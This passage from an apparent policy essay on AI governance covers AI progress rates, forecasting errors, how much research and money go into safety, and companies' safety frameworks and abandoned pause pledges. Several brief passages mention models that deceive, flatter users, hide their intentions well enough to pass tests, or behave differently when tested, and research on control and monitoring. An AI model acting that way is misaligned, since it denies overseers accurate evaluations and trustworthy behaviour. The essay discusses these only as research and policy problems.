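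The doubling time may also be getting shorter, since developers use AI to build AI. A METR team studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

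If the whole industry moved 1.4 times as fast as the 4.2-month trend, the doubling time would be three months, and the horizon would grow 64 times during an 18-month delay. This calculation may count some of the acceleration twice, because the 4.2-month trend may already include it. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A regulator estimating the speed of progress would need access to the redacted evidence.

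### What the multiple leaves out

A horizon that is 20 times longer does not make a model 20 times more capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

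Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more sweeping objection that no measure of AI capability has a unit that stays the same size across the scale, as a degree Celsius does. If Lewis is right, such charts can't show whether AI is "improving exponentially" or slowing down. That is a serious problem for extrapolating them to superintelligence. It matters less for a regulator, who mostly needs to know whether a model will be able to do particular things, such as break into a company's network, by the time a rule applies. A time horizon for hacking gives some evidence of this even if its units are uneven.

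Tests can also overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) projects time horizons from benchmark scores and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about research work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the projection is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

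Some of this gap comes from the projection, since METR did not measure 26.7 hours. In October, the forecaster Benjamin Todd thought the measured 80% horizon was on course to reach about six hours by the end of the year. But even six hours is 30 times OpenAI's figure, and there is other evidence of a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

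A constant gap between tests and real work would not change the lag calculation, because the calculation uses only the rate of growth. If every real-world horizon were one-thirtieth of the measured one, it would still double every four months. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer than 4.2 months and governments have more time than the table implies. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this. Criminals may also need less reliability than employers, because a hacker who fails four times out of five can try again.

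Saturated tests make progress look slower than it is, because once a model passes nearly every question, a better model can hardly score higher.

Rules also become outdated at very different rates. A duty to report serious incidents and a law that protects whistleblowers are as useful for a model with a 60-hour horizon as for one with a 3-hour horizon. A rule that applies above a fixed amount of computing power becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Rules that name a particular test become outdated even faster. The formula is therefore most informative about technical details, which lawmakers can leave to a regulator that can change them without a new law. Lawmakers still need to find people who can write a better test before models pass the old one.

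### How forecasters fared

A government could avoid some of the lag by writing rules for the models it expects in two years. That requires good forecasts, and most groups of forecasters have recently underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18.

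AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most researchers expected. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

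People who measure AI capabilities full-time made similar mistakes. In early 2026 a METR researcher predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, more than the roughly 20 hours implied by the long-run trend. Within weeks the forecast looked too low, as the researcher admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Todd says the early errors arose because nobody knew in 2025 whether the faster trend would continue, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it turned out to be wrong. If progress slows, the same approach could produce errors in the other direction. Eighteen months is also a short period, and a single unexpected acceleration can make many forecasts wrong at once.

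Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that new abilities spread slowly through the economy.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that can't trust forecasts might prefer to wait for evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose rules that do not work or do harm, but if they wait for strong evidence, a serious risk may arrive before they have any protection against it.

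Rapid progress makes both halves of the dilemma worse. During a year spent collecting evidence, the time horizon grows about sevenfold at d = 4.2, and some of the evidence will describe models that few people still use. Rules that a government writes in a hurry can go out of date for the same reason.

The safety report has had this difficulty too. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, but one report a year was soon judged too slow. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, published in February 2026, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year before. By April, according to Todd, METR's 80% horizon had already reached three hours.

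The 2026 edition said that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up. It also said that abilities were uneven, with models failing at some simple tasks while succeeding at very hard ones. It described an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably show how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. More testing will therefore not resolve the dilemma if the tests have this flaw.

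Incident reports and access for outside testers make sense whether the risks turn out to be large or small, because they cost relatively little and produce the evidence that a government would need for stricter rules. The automatic safety requirements that Bengio and colleagues proposed go further, and would remove most of the delay between discovering a danger and having a rule for it. However, someone has to notice when a model reaches the level that triggers them, and AISI's longest hacking tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, can no longer distinguish between the best models.

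## Measuring how much research goes into safety

Lawmakers can order developers to test their models, but researchers have to invent the tests and work out how to detect deception or stop an agent that misbehaves. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues wrote that research on such problems was lagging, citing an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

The three ways to measure safety research are to count papers, count people, or add up money and computing power. Papers are the easiest to count because they are public, but companies keep some research to themselves, and a paper that took a week counts as much as one that took a year. A headcount includes people who never publish, but it counts a researcher with a laptop the same as one with a thousand chips. Money and computing power come closest to measuring what a company gives up for safety, but outsiders know the least about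 them.

### Where the 1–3% figure came from

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* cites two sources for its estimate, both from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One is a 2022 report by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya on clusters of research in three areas of AI safety. Acharya later became one of the 25 authors of the *Science* paper. The other is an online almanac by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), accessed in February 2024.

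The field has no agreed boundary, so ETO had to draw one. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains the method:

1. CSET staff read research articles and marked each as safety research or not, revising the definition as they went.
2. ETO wrote simple rules for spotting safety articles, many of them based on keywords. It kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked out.
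3. It used those rules to label a larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on the labels.
4. It ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO warns that its classifier sometimes picks out the wrong articles and that its numbers are estimates, so it is fair to report the share as 1–3%.

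The definition is deliberately broad and covers any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with minimal side effects. Studies of racial bias in credit scoring or of self-driving cars that misread dirty road signs would qualify. But ETO leaves out research on AI that detects intruders in computer networks, which many people would call security research. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control would count far fewer of the 45,000 articles as relevant.

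ETO found that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. At that rate it doubles about every two and a half years. Its share of AI research stayed small because the rest of the field grew quickly too.

A later edition of the almanac, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. In the earlier edition, the American share was 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The American count fell even though the later edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a much busier year. ETO probably changed its data or its classifier in between, so the difference between the two editions is not a reliable measure of the trend.

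The later edition is more useful for comparing countries. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 and Chinese output by 365%, even though the almanac omits articles published only in Chinese. The later edition also shows that the number of papers is a poor measure of safety work at frontier companies. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not, probably because much of their safety work appears in reports and blog posts.

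### The newest count

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it into one of four groups: safety of frontier models, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The share classified as frontier-model safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

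The 2% and 8% figures are not comparable, so they don't show that safety's share of AI research has risen. The conference count leaves out most work on fairness and explainability, which ETO includes. Its percentage is a share of the papers at three selective conferences, while ETO's is a share of all English-language articles on AI. The 2026 figure is also incomplete because NeurIPS had not yet taken place.

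Within the conferences, however, the growth is too large to dismiss. They accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026. Going by the percentages, there were more than 300 other papers for each safety paper in 2019, and about 11 in 2026. Safety research is therefore catching up if one looks at the ratio, but still "lagging" if one looks at the difference between the two counts. That difference grew by some 7,000 papers, as the number of other papers rose from about 3,000 to about 11,000.

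Of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 55 are about testing for dangerous capabilities, 53 are about monitoring, and nine are about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its operators. A regulator would probably find these last three subjects the most useful, and together they make up 5% of the total. The true share is likely to be higher, since organisations such as METR and AISI publish many of their evaluations outside conferences.

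The classifier may have mislabeled some papers, and safety research is hard to separate from reliability research. But the project has published its instructions, code and the reasoning behind each label, so anyone who disagrees can define safety differently and count again.

### People and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These estimates cover only staff at organisations known for safety work, so they probably miss many university researchers who spend part of their time on it. The conference data suggest that this group is large. The project found links to safety organisations or their funders in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026.

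No reliable figure exists for total yearly spending on safety research. The largest gap in the data is company spending. Companies that publish accounts usually report research and development as one sum, and no standard rule defines which part of it is safety. Even an honest figure from a company would be hard to interpret. An interpretability researcher's salary clearly counts, but the cost of a training run that makes a model both more helpful and less likely to lie could be classed as either safety or capabilities spending.

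Grants are easier to see, though the published figures cover single programmes and some are old:

- Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months.
- AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025 with £15 million, then worth about $20 million.
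- The US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for safe AI in October 2023, under a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund.

Together these come to about $71 million. For comparison, Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. The division is

71 / 6,700 ≈ 1.1%.

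This compares three grant programmes, announced over almost two years, with six months at one company. It leaves out other grants and what companies spend on their own safety teams, so it doesn't estimate the whole field. But it shows that public and charitable money on this scale cannot make up for a company that neglects safety.

Total spending on safety research can instead be roughly estimated from the number of researchers. Using McAleese's figure of 600 technical researchers, and assuming each costs $500,000 a year including computing power, the total would be $300 million. OpenAI's research spending in early 2025 works out at $13.4 billion a year, so safety research everywhere would have cost about 2% as much as research at OpenAI alone. At $1 million per researcher, it would be about 4%. The cost per researcher is an assumption, and a few large experiments could make it much too low.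 Including research spending by Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developers would lower the percentage.

More research clearly goes into AI capabilities than into safety, but how much more is unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise finds that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and calls for more public and private money.

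Philanthropically funded safety research also depends heavily on one donor. The conference study found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten. If Open Philanthropy changed its priorities, much independent research could lose its funding.

### Should a third of the budget go to safety?

Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This would cover a wide range of work, including reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. They described a third as comparable to what the companies spend on capabilities. However, a company that gave a third to safety could still spend twice as much on other AI research.

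For OpenAI, a third of $13.4 billion would have been about $4.5 billion in 2025. That is 15 times the $300 million estimate for the whole field, and more than 60 times the three grant programmes combined. OpenAI already spent something on safety, so the extra cost would have been lower, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

Safety spending set as a fixed share of the budget grows automatically with it, whereas a fixed sum that looked generous in 2024 would be trivial now. A share is also easy to explain, and if it applied to every developer, it would weaken the incentive to race. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. If they are right, few companies will adopt such a share voluntarily.

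*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where the resources for safety research should come from. In its economic model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe without exceeding a cap on how much service customers lose or missing the deadline for each level of capability.

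Taking computing power from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each level for longer and makes customers wait longer for better AI. Which source is better depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development ends. If they would gain a lot, delay does more harm, and the computing power should come from customers. If they would gain less, some of it should come from capability research as well.

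Gan's model is built to find the best use of safety research. In its main example, moving computing power from customers to safety, especially in the early years, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is still high. When the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also took resources from capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured.

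Gan's results partly support both sides of the argument over a fixed share. Among the constant shares Gan tested, choosing one before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, so uncertainty is a weak reason to wait. The downside is larger if safety work also speeds up capabilities. And if early safety research is the most valuable, as in the main example, a constant share will be too low at first or too high later.

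The more practical objection is that a company could meet the target by renaming teams. ETO and the conference study differ on whether fairness and explainability count as safety, with no financial motive on either side. A company that must reach a third has a strong incentive to use the broadest definition available, and a regulator would struggle to show that it had cheated.

Requiring developers to report how much they put into safety seems a better first step than setting a quota. Each year, they could tell a regulator how they divided their money and computing power between safety and other work, using common definitions and audited figures. This would cost little, and after a year or two lawmakers would know how large a change a one-third quota would require.

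### A $10 billion public programme

Governments could also pay for the research themselves. In 2026 RAND, an American research institute, examined whether a $10 billion US programme on trustworthy AI could be justified. It used break-even analysis under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on a public discussion site.

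Break-even analysis is useful when nobody can agree on the probability of a disaster. Instead of estimating the benefit of a programme, the analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. In its simplest form, a programme that costs C pays for itself if

Δp × L + B ≥ C,

where L is the loss from a disaster, Δp is the amount by which the programme reduces its probability, and B is any other benefit, such as extra output from AI that people can rely on.

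If the programme costs $10 billion (C) and has no other benefits (B = 0), it breaks even by making a $1 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely. For a $10 trillion disaster, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. For a $100 billion disaster, the reduction must be ten points, which is a lot to expect from research. If more reliable AI also brought $4 billion in other benefits, each of these thresholds would fall by 40%. The disaster losses are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

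Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by orders of magnitude. Break-even analysis avoids this problem because a sceptic and a pessimist can accept the same threshold. But they still have to decide whether $10 billion of research could plausibly reach it, and someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% will say that no programme could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. Break-even analysis also compares the programme only with doing nothing. The same money might prevent more harm if the government spent it on securing hospitals and power grids, as advocates of resilience would prefer.

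### When safety research also improves capabilities

Some safety research makes AI more powerful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers interested in safety helped develop it to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. It then helped turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

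Such research is still worthwhile, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither safe nor useful. But companies will fund it anyway because it improves their products. The case for a quota or a public programme is stronger for research whose results customers don't notice, such as checking whether a model changes its behaviour when it detects a test.

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to distinguish progress in safety from progress in capabilities. They ran dozens of language models through standard tests of ability, combined the results into a single capability score for each model, and checked how closely scores on safety tests correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including scores on a popular test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher "safety" score as progress in safety without having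 done any safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Measures of bias, by contrast, had little relation to capability, and more capable models did worse on a test where knowledge useful for making weapons lowers the score. The case for funding research on these problems separately is stronger, because ordinary progress in AI does not solve them.

A correlation between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most capable models usually come from the richest companies, which can also afford more safety training. A good safety score could come from capability or from that training. The study is also from 2024, and a test that tracked capability then may not do so for agents that work for days. Still, its basic check takes little effort, and a funder could ask for it before accepting a higher score as evidence that a grant had worked.

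Safetywashing makes all the counts above less certain. If much of the growth in conference papers on safety is ordinary machine learning with a safety label, the rise to 8.3% overstates the growth in safety research. The conference study scored how central safety was to each paper but did not measure how much the paper reduced serious risks, because language models judge this poorly and people disagree about it.

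### Is there anyone to spend the money on?

Money might not be the main constraint. If OpenAI had given a third of its 2025 research budget to the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's estimate, each would have received about $7.4 million. No field could quickly spend that much on hiring, because new researchers need supervision and experienced people are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) includes a talent fellowship in its proposal for US research on AI assurance and security, which suggests that it sees recruitment as part of the problem.

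Two things weaken this objection. Funders can spend a great deal on computing power without hiring anyone, because experiments on frontier models are expensive and many academics cannot afford them. The conference data also show that researchers from outside the established safety organisations can move into the field quickly, since they wrote most of the safety papers in 2026. It is less clear whether they work on the most important problems, and the study recommends that funders now worry more about the quality and relevance of research than about the number of papers and researchers.

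A rapid increase in funding would therefore probably waste some of the money. A gradual increase, with early spending on training and computing power, would be easier to use well, but rapid progress in AI capabilities leaves less time for it.

### Can AI do the research?

AI agents may help make up for the shortage of researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

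The title describes the failures as "well-characterized". Each of the ten had a measurement, so an agent could try an idea, check the score and try again. That suits AI, which can repeat the cycle far more often than a person. But many of the problems that worry safety researchers most have no such score. If a model hides its intentions well enough to pass every test, an agent that works by improving test results has nothing to improve, and might even train the model to hide them better. It is also uncertain whether methods that work on small models will work on frontier ones.

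Where no score exists, researchers have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability by giving models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

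Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because there were only 92 pairs. Someone guessing at random would get at least that many right, about 55, roughly 4% of the time. Since this was the best result of several models, the chance that at least one would score this well by luck is higher than 4%. The newer models' results are also consistent with luck. The human figure is an estimate too, and experts' preferences may turn out to be wrong. But nothing in these results suggests that models are close to choosing a safety research agenda by themselves.

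This matters because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose safety researchers spend 80% of their time building and running experiments and 20% deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2) ≈ 3.6.

If capability research has clearer scores and human judgement takes up less of the time, say 5%, the same tools speed it up about 6.9 times. Safety research would then fall further behind capability research, even though it would move much faster than before. The percentages are invented, but the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was also on well-defined tasks, which is a reason to take the pattern seriously.

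A company can change the outcome by assigning more of the AI systems that do its research to safety problems. These systems require computing power instead of salaries, so as they do more of the work, headcount becomes a poorer measure of how seriously a company takes safety. A regulator would need to know how the company divides its computing power between safety research and other work.

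## Checking what companies have promised

Much of what outsiders know about a developer's precautions comes from documents the developer wrote. The most important are safety frameworks, published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account. A law that only requires a company to publish a framework and follow it is no stricter than the framework, so it makes sense to check the frameworks before the laws.

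### What companies signed in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) among them. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

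Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and make it possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, with no exception for what rivals were doing.

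An earlier promise had already given reason for doubt. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 Politico had reported that three of them had not yet given AISI this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

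Most of the big American developers published a framework. Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies with one by December 2025. But Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

According to the UK government, 27 nations also promised in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Two years later, companies were still using their own. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's covers events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a risk that xAI's policy covers but OpenAI's does not.

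### One framework, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the most detailed frameworks. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. One of its thresholds concerns AI that does AI research, and the policy deals with it in five steps:

1. **Capability threshold.** A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.
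2. **Test.** Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest such pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. It does not commit to a particular evaluation, because it thinks nobody can yet specify the right ones in advance.
3. **Required safeguards.** Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, to run ambitious security projects, and to publish a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. A separate column lists what the whole industry ought to do. There, a developer must argue convincingly that neither hackers working for a state nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.
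4. **Who decides.** Anthropic determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to keep the company to its mission, can request an external review of a risk report and has the power to approve the reviewers.
5. **If the safeguards are not ready.** Anthropic does not promise to stop on its own. It has made some further commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

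Doubling the speed of progress is a harder condition to meet than it sounds, because progress compounds. Suppose a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled in speed when the company makes an 81-fold gain in one year.

Findings that METR published in November suggest that Anthropic was already close to double the previous pace. But the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, so whether a company concluded that it had crossed the threshold could depend on how cautious or impatient it was.

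Anthropic had the same difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In November the company said it had activated part of the new policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

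### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a different fifth step. PC Gamer quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0.

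Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem much like the one in the race model. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

The argument has some merit. A pause by one company might achieve little, and might make things worse if that company is the most careful. But every developer can believe it is the most careful, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic could also have kept the promise with a narrow exception for the situation it feared. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any lab's promises. In April,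 version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. That had always been true, and being free to pause is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

Other companies made similar changes. The table shows where the five largest American developers stood on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Latest framework | Position on stopping |
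|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause alone; some commitments depend on rivals |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Would halt development at its highest risk level, but may adjust requirements if rivals do less; leaders can overrule the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Effectively voided its earlier pause commitments; unclear who could halt a release apart from top executives |
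| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Weakened its pause commitments; gives the board no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision on release |

One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI's framework already took rivals' behaviour into account in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, so OpenAI cannot have been following Anthropic. Competition probably pushed both companies in the same direction.

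The frameworks also improved in some respects. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment, and Meta's covers loss of control. But while the companies have become more specific about which dangers they look for, they have become vaguer about what they will give up if they find one. This is hard to reconcile with their promise in Seoul. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

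### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. For its July 2026 index, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the grades to points (4 for an A, 2 for a C and 0 for an F), averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

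The second set of grades comes from SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit. It examines only the frameworks and scores them on 65 criteria borrowed from other high-risk industries. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject and 100% if its measures are exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

| Company | Overall grade in the AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety | SaferAI score, July 2025 |
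|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | 22% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 18% |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest domain across the industry. The reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that it had been using a model widely internally for some time before outside testers finished their work.

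Both organisations rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the institute's framework domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The institute is also an interested party. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and companies can earn credit in its index for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Three of the seven reviewers (Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger) co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper. They are qualified to judge, but someone who disagreed with that paper would expect them to be strict.

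A common objection is that such grades measure documents more than conduct. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The objection is largely right about SaferAI's grades. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. A company could therefore raise its score by improving its written policies without changing its conduct.

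It is only partly right about the institute, which also looks at test results, lawsuits, the treatment of whistleblowers and published research. xAI failed the current harms domain partly because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children. But the institute relies mostly on public information, has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and cannot see how well a company protects its model weights. A company that hides its failures could therefore do better than one that admits them. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed two small lapses. It had completed a round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then changed the required interval between tests from three months to six.

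Written promises still matter because they let employees, journalists and courts compare what a company does with what it said it would do. A low grade for a company's framework is good evidence that this comparison will be difficult, but much weaker evidence that the company is reckless.

### Can companies regulate themselves?

One argument for self-regulation is that developers see dangerous abilities first and have the expertise, staff and computing power to study them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward scheme. Few regulators could have built such a system. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also show the limits of self-regulation, because the company set the goal, judged whether it had succeeded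 and then removed the goal from its list.

Companies can also change their rules quickly. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in about the time it took China to produce one set of rules on generative AI. A company can loosen a rule just as quickly, right before following it becomes expensive.

The third argument is about reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

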